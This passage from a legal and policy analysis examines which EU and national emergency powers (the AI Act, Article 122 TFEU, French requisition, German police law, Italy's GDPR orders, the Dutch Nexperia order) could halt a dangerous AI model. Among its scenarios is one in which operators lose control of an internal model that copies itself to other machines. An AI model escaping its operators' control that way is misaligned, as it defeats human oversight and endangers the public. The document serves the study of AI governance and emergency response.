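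The textual counterargument is that an exception matters only if the rule applies. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* states that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* concludes that models used exclusively for internal AI research also fall outside the Code, and calls this a crucial gap for loss-of-control scenarios. Parliament and the Council included "putting into service" in the wording on systems but omitted it from the wording on models. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot change it. Pistillo uses that principle to argue that recital 109 cannot widen the research exemption, and an opponent could use the same principle against recital 97.

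Pistillo also considers the broader argument that "placing on the market" already includes a provider's use of a model in its own business. Pistillo acknowledges that this would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The guidelines also do not fully support the argument, because their example covers only internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

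Still, excluding internal models would have the odd result that the Act covers a company's internal use of a narrow AI tool but not its internal use of a far more capable general-purpose model. Pistillo uses this point to defend the wider reading. A court could avoid the odd result by treating recital 97 as explaining what "placing on the market" means rather than adding to it. This would be easiest if the company sells in the EU and the internal model keeps its European products running, and hardest if the model is unreleased and is used only to research its successor. A helpful-only version of a released model raises less difficulty, because under the Commission's guidelines it is the same model as the one already on the market.

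Even a court victory for the Commission would do little to help officials facing Case C. Kwon and Casper find that, for models used only internally, the Commission mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. Detailed reports on what a model can do are due only when the company places it on the market. Under the Code, the first report of a serious incident is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, which is a long time if a model is copying itself to other machines. Any request for mitigation would go to the developer, which may be unable to comply in Case C.

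### A developer that never sells in the EU

A company can avoid most of these arguments by staying out of the European market. Suppose an American developer rents a data centre in Sweden, trains a model there and sells it only in the United States. Under Article 2(1), the Act's coverage depends on where the developer supplies the model, not where it is trained, so training in Sweden does not bring it under the Act. The developer would also have a strong case that it need not send the notice under Article 52.

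If another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, the European Commission would normally treat the original developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the company selling the product becomes the provider. The Commission could ask that company to withdraw the model from the European market, but the company would not control the chips in Sweden. To shut those down, officials would have to use a law other than the AI Act, most likely Swedish emergency law.

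## Emergency powers of the EU institutions and the member states

The EU has no general emergency power. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), it has only the powers that the member states have given it in the treaties, and Article 4(2) makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". To stop a training run that the AI Act does not cover, the EU institutions would need another legal basis. They could try Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, or sanctions. If none of these fits, the decision falls to a national government.

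### Article 122 and the "economic situation"

Article 122(1) TFEU allows the Council to adopt measures that are "appropriate to the economic situation" (quoted in Just Security), for example when some products become very hard to obtain. The Commission must propose the measure, and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament has no vote, according to *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service. Under its new rules of procedure, Parliament can only invite the Commission to explain why it chose this article.

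The procedure can be quick. In July 2022, as Russian gas supplies fell, the Commission proposed a regulation to cut member states' gas consumption, and the Council adopted it 16 days later. On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to immobilise the Russian central bank's assets in the EU, nine days after the Commission proposed it. Until then, as the Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025) explains, all 27 governments had to agree every six months to keep the assets frozen, so the change also removed each government's veto. SAFE, a programme of defence loans, took 69 days from its proposal in March 2025 to its adoption in May.

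The measure on Russian assets is the closest precedent for a halt order because it forbids companies to do something, whereas most other measures under Article 122 have provided loans or managed shortages. A similar regulation could forbid data centres in the EU to train or run a particular model, though national authorities would have to enforce it. The AI Act's exclusion of research and development would not necessarily protect the developer. As Mańko points out, a measure under Article 122 ranks alongside ordinary EU legislation, so a court cannot annul it merely because it conflicts with an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act.

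The main obstacle to using Article 122(1) is the word "economic", which the Council's lawyers take to mean that measures must be economic in nature. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing privately, would also allow non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. On this broader view, the Council could probably act against a released model that was breaking into banks and electricity networks (Case B). For a model still in training (Case A), the Council could cite a scholar quoted by Mańko, who thinks it is enough that the economic situation "risks becoming" problematic. A model that might help somebody make a biological weapon fits Article 122(1) less well, because the main danger is to people's lives.

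The Council's lawyers also say that these measures must be temporary and must not replace normal procedures. However, the Council has already used Article 122 to create two permanent frameworks, for emergency support in 2016 and for medical supplies in 2022, whose powers apply only when activated in a crisis. It could set up a similar framework for AI emergencies, so that officials would not have to draft a regulation during one.

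Parliament has asked the Court of Justice to decide whether the Council could lawfully use Article 122 for SAFE. Finabel (2026), which promotes cooperation between European armies, calls this a test case for the outer limits of the article. Parliament brought the case in August 2025 but asked the Court to keep SAFE in effect until it rules, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* page, and Eunews (2025) reported that the case would not have suspended the programme anyway. A halt order under Article 122 could likewise stay in force for a year or more before judges ruled on its legal basis, unless the developer obtained interim relief.

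### The internal market act and sanctions

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, or Regulation 2024/2747, has applied since May 2026. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can propose an "emergency mode" if a crisis severely disrupts free movement or supply chains. The Commission must base its proposal on concrete and reliable evidence. The Council then activates the mode for six months by adopting an implementing act, which needs only a qualified majority. The regulation is too new to know how quickly this process works in practice.

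Speed would make little difference, because the emergency mode exists to keep goods, services and workers moving. The Commission originally wanted the power to make companies prioritise particular orders without their consent, but Parliament and the Council removed it, according to *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* in the Common Market Law Review. The Commission therefore cannot use the act to force a company to produce something, and nothing in the act suggests that the Commission could force one to stop. The act could even hinder a halt, since it restricts the barriers member states may put up during an emergency.

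Sanctions, by contrast, are designed to stop activity. Under Article 215 TFEU, the Council can cut economic relations with a country or restrict named people, companies and groups. All member governments must first agree on a foreign policy decision, so any one of them can block it. The Council can then adopt the sanctions regulation by qualified majority and only has to inform Parliament. When governments agree, the process can take days. The EU banned the Russian broadcaster RT within a week of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

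Since 2019 the EU has also had a sanctions regime for cyberattacks from outside the EU. If a Chinese developer knowingly supported such attacks, the Council could add it to the existing sanctions list. EU companies would have to freeze the developer's assets and could no longer provide it with money or equipment, which would probably stop them from renting it servers. Sanctions would not shut down the developer's computers in China. They would also be a poor legal basis for stopping an accident at Mistral, because a French company's loss of control over its own model is hardly a foreign policy matter.

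### France

Unlike the EU institutions, national governments command police forces and do not have to present a danger as an economic or foreign policy problem. But their emergency laws differ greatly. Sweden, where Mistral will have a site at Borlänge, wrote its main requisition law for war and the danger of war. France, Mistral's home country, can do much more in peacetime.

Requisition under the French defence code is probably the best fit for halting AI development. The French parliament rewrote these rules in August 2023. They apply when there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, to the protection of the population, to the country's territory or to the continuity of its institutions. The government can then issue a decree in the Council of Ministers, the weekly cabinet meeting chaired by the President, to requisition any person or company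 and any goods or services needed to counter the threat. In urgent cases the Prime Minister can order a requisition alone if the interests of national defence justify it. The code sets no maximum duration, but the government must end the measures once it no longer needs them. It must also compensate the owners. Refusing to comply is a crime.

A state usually requisitions things to use them. To halt Mistral's training run, the government would have to argue that it needed control of the chips to counter the threat. It could then leave them switched off. The words "foreseeable threat" would help in Case A, where the model has not yet harmed anyone. Requisition would also be useful in Case C, where operators have lost control of an internal model, because the government could requisition the services of the developer's engineers and of an electricity supplier or network company.

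A prefect could act even faster in the first few hours. Prefects represent the state in each French department, and Article L. 2215-1 of the local government code gives them their own power to respond to urgent threats to public order or safety. When their ordinary police powers are not enough, they can requisition goods, services and people, and order "any useful measure" until the threat has ended. The prefect of Essonne would hold this power for the site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Prefects used it in 2010 and 2022 to order striking fuel workers back to their posts, so the best-known cases involved restarting an activity. The wording would also cover stopping one, although a court would ask why the prefect considered the danger so urgent.

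The state of emergency, under an Act of 1955, is better known but less suitable. The government can declare it by decree in the Council of Ministers if there is imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or an event grave enough to count as a public disaster. It lasts 12 days, and only Parliament can extend it. The government declared one on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, and Parliament extended it until November 2017. The Act is mainly about people and crowds. Officials can restrict movement, confine suspects to their homes, close meeting places, and search premises and copy the data they find there. The power to close meeting places does not cover data centres. The interior minister can cut off online services, but only those that incite or glorify terrorism. The declaration would be useful for a halt mainly because it also allows the government to use its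 requisition powers.

France has blocked a digital service in an emergency without clear statutory authority. During riots in New Caledonia in May 2024, the Prime Minister blocked TikTok throughout the territory for two weeks. The government relied on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French judges developed to let officials exceed their normal powers in a crisis. In April 2025 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, annulled the decision. It accepted that a prime minister may cut off a service in exceptional circumstances, but only if no milder measure is immediately available, and only for as long as it takes to find one. The TikTok block had been total and had no end date. A government that wanted to block a hosted model in Case B could follow this judgment by ordering a short block while it looked for a milder measure. An unlawful block can still achieve its purpose,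 since this one had ended ten months before the court ruled.

Article 16 of the French constitution gives the President the widest emergency power. The President can use it only when there is a grave and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments, and the constitutional authorities are no longer functioning properly. The President must consult the Prime Minister, the presidents of both houses of Parliament and the Constitutional Council, but does not need their consent. The President can then take whatever measures the circumstances demand, so ordering a halt to AI development would be legally simple. After 30 days, members of Parliament can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold, and after 60 days the Council must examine this on its own initiative.

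Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16. He did so after a group of generals seized power in Algiers in April 1961. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers for five months. Even a very dangerous model would not meet the second condition while ministers and Parliament could still work normally. If an AI system had already stopped them from doing so, a presidential order to shut it down might well come too late.

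### Germany

German emergency law requires more agreement before the government can act, partly because presidents of the Weimar Republic had abused their emergency powers. For defence purposes, the Economic Security Act (*Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz*) allows the federal government to regulate the production, supply and use of industrial goods and electricity by ordinance. An ordinance could in principle forbid companies to use chips for AI training, or ration a data centre's electricity. But the government can put these powers into effect only after meeting one of the thresholds in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

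A state of defence under Article 115a has the highest threshold. It requires an armed attack on Germany or the imminent threat of one. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must declare it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all its members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must consent. Article 80a sets lower thresholds. The Bundestag can declare a "state of tension", which the Basic Law does not define, by two-thirds of the votes cast. It can also approve the use of a particular law, normally by a simple majority. A NATO decision can also activate the powers if the German government consents. Germany has never declared a state of defence or a state of tension.

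The simple majority is the most realistic of these routes, and the Bundestag could vote within days if the government had a majority. The government would still have to show a defence purpose. That would be fairly easy if a hostile state were attacking German networks with AI, but much harder if a German company had lost control of its own model. The Federal Requisitioning Act (*Bundesleistungsgesetz*) of 1956 is a little broader, since officials can requisition equipment and premises to avert a threat to the existence of the federation or one of its states. Dutch ministers used a comparable old law, the Goods Availability Act, against the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

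The government can use two other federal laws without a vote in the Bundestag, and it used both during the 2022 energy crisis. Section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act allows the economics ministry, with the agreement of the foreign and finance ministries, to forbid or require particular acts in foreign trade to protect essential security interests. On 4 April 2022 the ministry used this power to put Gazprom Germania, a Russian-owned gas company, under the control of Germany's network regulator, three days after the Russian parent announced it was giving the company up. Such an order lapses after six months unless the government replaces it with an ordinance. The ministry could similarly forbid a data centre in Frankfurt from renting chips to a foreign developer, but it could not use the law against a German developer that trained its model in Germany and had no dealings abroad.

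The other law is the Energy Security Act. In September 2022 the government used it to take control of the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian oil company, for six months at a time. This power covers only companies that run critical energy infrastructure. The Act also lets the government ration energy, but only to protect the energy supply. The government could cut off data centres during a severe shortage, whether or not their models were dangerous.

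For a sudden emergency, ordinary police law is more useful. Each of Germany's 16 states allows its police and public order authorities to take the measures needed to avert a concrete danger, meaning a particular case in which harm is sufficiently likely. If the danger is already present, they can seize objects, but they must return them once it has passed. If nothing else will work, they can also give orders to people who did not cause the danger, such as the owner of a building. In Case C, officers in Frankfurt could therefore order the operator of a data centre to disconnect a model without waiting for the federal government. In Case A they would struggle, because a forecast of what a model might be able to do after another month of training is not obviously a concrete danger.

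### Whether EU law allows a national halt

A company that received such an order would probably argue that EU law forbids it. Its strongest support is the AI Act's first recital, which states that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them. The company would add that the Act exists so that developers don't have to follow 27 sets of national rules.

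The government has good replies, since the Act has few rules on training that a national order could contradict, and it leaves national security to the member states. A national government therefore has more freedom in cases where the Act applies less. A French order to stop a training run (Case A) or disconnect an out-of-control internal model (Case C) would be easier to defend on this point than an order to withdraw a released chatbot (Case B), because the Act has its own procedures for that.

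The order would also have to comply with the treaty rules on free movement, because a halt at Mistral would affect its customers in other member states. Article 36 TFEU allows restrictions on trade in goods for reasons such as public security and the protection of human life. Most AI companies sell access over the internet, which is a service, so Article 52 matters more. It allows exceptions for public policy, public security and public health. The Court of Justice interprets these exceptions narrowly and requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

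The *Omega* case shows how a local order can pass this test. In 1994 the city of Bonn used its general police powers to ban a laser-tag business from running games that simulated killing. The business used equipment from a British company, and the games were legal in Britain. In 2004 the Court of Justice upheld the ban because it protected human dignity, a fundamental value in Germany, and went no further than necessary. By the same reasoning, a city should be able to disconnect a model that is attacking hospitals. A government ban on all training above a certain size would be harder to justify as proportionate.

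Article 114(10) TFEU provides for harmonising laws such as the AI Act to include, where appropriate, a safeguard clause that lets member states take provisional measures under EU supervision. A government cannot rely on Article 114(10) directly, because the clause has to be in the law itself. The AI Act's safeguard procedure, in Articles 79 and 81, does not cover general-purpose models.

The treaty's two security exceptions apply in narrower circumstances. Article 346 allows a member state to protect its essential security interests in connection with the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material". This might cover a model a defence company built for weapons, but not an ordinary commercial model that somebody could misuse. The article also lets a government withhold information from the EU if disclosing it would harm those interests. Article 347 covers measures a state takes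 during war, a serious threat of war, or internal disturbances serious enough to affect law and order. It requires member states to consult each other about the effects on the internal market, but they do not have to agree.

A government also cannot avoid review just by citing national security. The Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about bulk retention of telephone and internet data, that a national security purpose does not in itself make EU law inapplicable. Even so, EU law is unlikely to stop a national halt in its first days. When Greece imposed a trade embargo on what is now North Macedonia in February 1994, the Commission sued Greece and asked the Court for an interim order against the embargo. The Court refused in June, and the embargo lasted until the two countries reached an agreement in 1995.

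### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European authorities have come closest to halting an AI company's service by using data protection law. Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows national authorities to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot can hardly operate without processing its users' data, so a ban can amount to an order to close the service in that country. The AI Act leaves these powers intact.

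ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the president issued the order alone under an internal rule for urgent cases, and that the full board ratified it on 8 April. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and offered to cooperate.

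The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April. The conditions included a clear privacy notice, ways for people to object to the use of their data for training, a tool for correcting or deleting false information about them, and an age check. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that the service returned on 28 April. It had been unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, while OpenAI continued to run the same models for users elsewhere.

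The case went on for another three years. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches around ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a bank guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the ordinary court in Rome, annulled the decision, holding that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland's authority. Under the "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

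The judgment concerned only the decision of November 2024, so it did not overturn the 2023 block. But it would affect a similar order today, because the Garante no longer leads cross-border cases against OpenAI. The Tribunale di Roma pointed to the exception in Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows any national authority concerned to take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection. These measures apply only in that authority's territory and last at most three months. The Garante could probably still block ChatGPT immediately, but it would need the Irish authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to keep the block in place.

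*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case nobody can punish that conduct. The critique adds that DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel, could use the same reasoning by opening an EU office and having it recognised shortly before a fine. The authority about to impose the fine would then lose the case.

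The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese firms behind DeepSeek for information. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to them and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected their position because people in Italy could still use the website. The order, effective on receipt, forbade the firms to process the data of people in Italy. This time the Garante called the limitation definitive, although its investigation had only just begun. The breaches it cited included storing users' data in China without the required safeguards. It also reminded the firms that they could face fines and criminal penalties if they disobeyed.

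DeepSeek appears to have been available in Italy in December 2025 despite the ban. That month, more than ten months after another Italian authority had told DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, AGCM (2025), which enforces competition and consumer law, closed an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about false answers. AGCM described the web chat as accessible from Italy, and on 10 December its officials recorded DeepSeek's answers to questions in Italian. It also accepted DeepSeek's promises to improve its service for Italians, including by showing its terms in Italian to users with Italian internet addresses. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ban as continuing in March 2026, but its description of DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market" seems inconsistent with AGCM's evidence.

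The difference in compliance probably has more to do with the companies than with the orders, which the Garante issued under the same article. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe and was setting up an Irish subsidiary when the Garante acted. DeepSeek had no office outside China, so the Garante had no local managers to summon and probably no local assets to collect a fine from. The Garante also addressed its order only to the two Chinese firms and did not tell Italian internet providers to block the website.

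Data protection authorities have also interrupted training. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause its plans to train models on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and better ways to object, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In August 2024, the Irish authority went to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said in an opinion on AI models that an authority could order a developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data, if deletion was proportionate.

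These cases are relevant to Case A because an authority acted before a finished model had harmed anyone. But Meta and X only had to stop using certain data and could keep training on the rest. An authority that considered a model too dangerous to train would have to find a breach of data protection law, and the developer might be able to fix the breach by removing Europeans' data and restarting the training run.

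## The Dutch government's order against Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars, phones and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used an emergency law from 1952 to forbid changes at Nexperia without his permission. According to the Dutch government, this was the first use of the law. The minister needed only days to act against a foreign-owned technology company, but his order did not stop any work. China's response soon left European carmakers short of chips.

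### The Goods Availability Act

The Act (*Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*) began as a supplement to requisition. Officials can requisition only goods that are still available, so in 1952 the Dutch government wanted a way to prevent goods from being lost before they were needed for a war effort.

The trigger has since become much broader. The original law, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (Staatsblad, 1952), referred to war, the danger of war and related extraordinary circumstances. An amending law, *Invoeringswet Coördinatiewet uitzonderingstoestanden* (Staatsblad, 1996), replaced this with "extraordinary circumstances". Today any minister can issue an order that they judge necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), members of parliament asked Karremans which emergency he had in mind. He replied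 that an emergency need only be imaginable, and that a serious threat to economic security can count as one. On that reading, the threshold is lower than for a French requisition, which requires a present or foreseeable threat.

Article 2 of the 1952 text lets a minister forbid the holder of a good from altering it, moving it or using it differently without written permission. The minister can also order specific changes, forbid the holder from using up or processing the good, or require proper maintenance. The holder may have to comply outside the Netherlands.

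Under the original Act, inspectors can demand documents and enter premises, with police help if necessary. If a company disobeys, the minister can have others carry out the order at the company's expense and can require its staff to help. Deliberate disobedience is a crime, which in 1952 carried a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The state must compensate holders for losses the order causes.

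### Twelve days from warning to order

The ministry received its first warning on 18 September 2025, according to the timeline Karremans (2025) gave Parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*. The reports alleged that Nexperia was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company controlled and largely owned by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. They also described advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. On 25 September, Karremans decided in principle to intervene. He contacted the Prime Minister and several other members of the government, and issued the order on 30 September.

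Karremans did not need approval from Parliament or a court. Parliament received its first letter about the order on 14 October, two days after the news became public. Karremans later explained that he had told few people because a leak might have prompted the transfers he wanted to prevent. An official who feared that a developer would copy its model weights abroad would have the same reason for secrecy.

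For up to a year, the order prohibited Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business operations or personnel, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Karremans could therefore block a transfer of technology or the dismissal of European managers, but he did not take over the company. His letter of 19 November, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), describes the state as a supervisor that could stop harmful decisions. Normal production and exports had to continue.

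The order applied to the whole group, including factories outside Europe. Minister Karremans explained in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025) that it worked through the head office's control of its subsidiaries, so the board's cooperation was very important. This was a weakness while the board's most powerful member was the man whose conduct had prompted the order.

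### What the court did

The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, soon removed that weakness. Several of Nexperia's other directors asked the court for an inquiry on 1 October. It provisionally suspended Zhang on 1 or 2 October (Karremans gave Parliament both dates). After a hearing on 6 and 7 October, it kept him suspended and appointed a temporary director with a casting vote. It also transferred control of all but one of the shares to an administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares but no longer has a majority of the votes.

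The court applied ordinary company law, asking whether there were valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly and which measures would serve the company's interests. The state joined the case in support of the directors, but in a summary of a later ruling, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal stated that the minister's order had played no role in its decision.

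The court went further than Karremans, the minister, by changing who made the company's decisions, while his order gave him only a veto over certain ones. The order was suspended after 50 days, but the court's measures were still in force more than a year later. The order was the only check on Zhang for at most two days before the court suspended him. Karremans still had a reason to keep the order after the court acted, because the court protects the company's interests, which could one day conflict with his aim of protecting Europe's supply of chips.

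That conflict would be much more severe in an AI emergency, because stopping a frontier project would usually damage the developer. If some directors of a Dutch developer thought a model could ruin the company, they might persuade the Enterprise Chamber to suspend a reckless chief executive within days. But no director would bring a case if the whole board wanted to continue development. The advocate general at the Amsterdam court can also request an inquiry in the public interest, but the judges would still have to find something wrong with how the company was run.

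### China's export controls and the suspension

On 4 October, four days after the minister's order, China imposed an export control measure aimed specifically at Nexperia. It required the company's Chinese sites to have a licence to deliver chips to customers. Karremans had expected the order to be sensitive in Beijing, and had told the Chinese authorities almost immediately that it was not directed against China.

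China could do a lot of damage because Nexperia relies on Chinese plants to finish many of its chips. Factories in Germany and the UK produce most of the silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips, package them and test them. About 70% of shipments had come from the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, its local head told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). The minister had acted to secure the supply of chips, but within weeks slow and uncertain licensing led to shortages, and some customers had to stop production. The car industry suffered most.

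Another cause, besides the export controls, was a split within Nexperia that a licence from Beijing could not repair. Nexperia's Chinese units had stopped obeying the head office, according to the company's *Update on company developments* (2025). The company accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating corporate seals, which Chinese companies use to authorise documents.

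On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after Dutch officials held talks in Beijing. His stated reasons were that China appeared to be granting licences, that a suspension would help the negotiations, and that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the conduct that had worried him. He also relied on the court's measures, which remained in place. Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites.

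The suspension did not withdraw the order, and in December Karremans told Parliament that the cabinet was keeping it in reserve. But he had limited the order to one year at most, so it would have expired by the end of September 2026 unless a minister renewed it. The law firm CMS reported in *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) that carmakers had found ways around the shortage by March.

### The dispute in 2026

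On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation. It found signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation, under the threat of upcoming sanctions, and that the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It kept all its earlier measures in place because it thought Nexperia needed calm to repair its supply chain. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026), the court also had doubts about some of Wingtech's actions since October 2025. Two investigators must report before the court can make a final finding of mismanagement, and the court warned that this could easily take more than six months.

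Wingtech promised to "exhaust all legal means" to regain control (Li, *China's Wingtech voices 'disappointment' over Dutch court ruling in Nexperia case*, 2026). In July the Dutch and Chinese governments agreed to create better conditions for the companies to settle (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026), but the companies kept suing each other. In August a court in Dongguan froze about 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of Nexperia's assets. Wingtech is also seeking 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and other defendants for carrying out the Dutch measures or helping to enforce them (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese units in Amsterdam for about $2 billion. Wingtech disputes both the allegations and the amount (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects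 allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in Dongguan, China, within seven days, Evertiq reported in *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). One claim sought to end the Dutch investigation, and the other sought all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the investigation continued. Most of the new obligations the court imposed carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

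The same ruling allows the court-appointed officials to look for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep Nexperia's Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest, which Wingtech calls expropriation. The officials deny seeking to divide Nexperia but consider the Chinese units already separate in practice. They have added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost supply.

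Wingtech has directed these lawsuits and appeals at Nexperia and the court's measures rather than at the minister's order. Karremans noted in his first letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 14 October, that anyone affected could object to the order. Wingtech could also seek compensation under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. It is unclear whether Wingtech has done either. In a treaty case, the distinction between the minister and the court would matter less, because international law holds a state responsible for the acts of both. But the order itself might be a weak basis for a large claim, since it left Wingtech's shares alone and lasted only 50 days.

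### Whether the Act could stop an AI model

Chips and data centres are clearly goods. There is also a fairly strong case that model weights are goods, because the 1952 Act defines goods as all things, movable or immovable, "corporeal as well as incorporeal". A court would apply the definition now in force, which may differ. But Karremans used the Act to protect Nexperia's know-how and intellectual property, so the government evidently thinks it still covers more than physical objects. If a foreign parent company were about to move a Dutch developer's weights abroad, a minister could probably forbid the transfer.

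The 1952 Act is harder to apply to computing capacity, because the Act covers goods and a customer who rents capacity is buying a service. The minister could avoid this problem by applying the order to the chips. The Act applies to anyone who owns, possesses or uses a good, so both the cloud company and its customer could receive an order.

The wording would even allow a halt. Training changes a model's weights at every step, so a ban on changing them without permission would stop a training run (Case A). A ban on changes would leave a released model (Case B) running as before, so the minister would instead have to order the operator to change how it uses the chips, by switching them off or giving them another task. Article 2 of the 1952 text allows such orders too.

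Whether the minister could lawfully use the Act for this purpose is harder to answer. Dutch administrative law forbids officials to use a power for any purpose other than the one it was granted for, and this power exists to keep goods available. A minister might argue that a model capable of shutting down power stations threatens the supply of electricity and almost everything else. The Nexperia order offers some support for this argument, because Karremans froze one set of goods, the company's means of production, to protect the supply of another, its chips. But he did so to keep a factory running, and a judge might well refuse to extend the same reasoning to an order that made working computers idle. The connection to the supply of goods would be weaker still if the danger were that a model might help somebody build a biological weapon.

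If operators had lost control of an internal model (Case C), an order to the head office would achieve little. Nexperia's Dutch managers could not make their Chinese subsidiaries obey, and a developer might be just as powerless over a model running on machines abroad. Within the Netherlands, the enforcement provisions would be more useful than the order. Inspectors could enter a data centre with the police and require the operator's staff to disconnect the machines, and in urgent cases they would not have to give a written warning first.

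A halt would also have higher direct costs for the state than the Nexperia order did. Nexperia could keep producing and selling, so the order itself should have caused the company little loss. But a developer forced to leave thousands of expensive chips idle could claim compensation for every week of the halt.

### The price of retaliation

China's export controls probably helped to end the minister's order, though they did not restore Wingtech's control of Nexperia. Karremans could offer in negotiations to suspend the order because it was his own, but the decision to return Zhang to his post belonged to the court. A halt that depends on one minister's decision may therefore be quick to impose and easy to bargain away. In an AI emergency, a foreign government could use similar pressure to get a dangerous model switched back on.

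The pressure a halt would attract depends on who owns the developer and what the owner's country supplies. An order against the French developer Mistral would give China little reason to retaliate. If a European government stopped an American company's model, the US government could restrict chips or cloud services. Europe depends on these far more than it depended on Nexperia's plant in Dongguan.

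Private companies could also be sued for obeying a government's order. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan from those it accuses of carrying out the Dutch measures, so a cloud company with assets in China might hesitate to disconnect a Chinese customer on a European minister's orders. Officials who need that company's engineers in the first hours of an emergency would have to persuade it that disobeying them would be worse for it than a lawsuit in Dongguan.

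## The UK Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows British ministers to make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws on almost any subject. They would have far more freedom than the Dutch minister, who had to fit his order into a law about keeping goods available. The regulations could bind the developer, the cloud company, the landlord and the electricity supplier at once. But ministers can make them only in an emergency as the Act defines it, and no government appears ever to have made any.

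### What counts as an emergency

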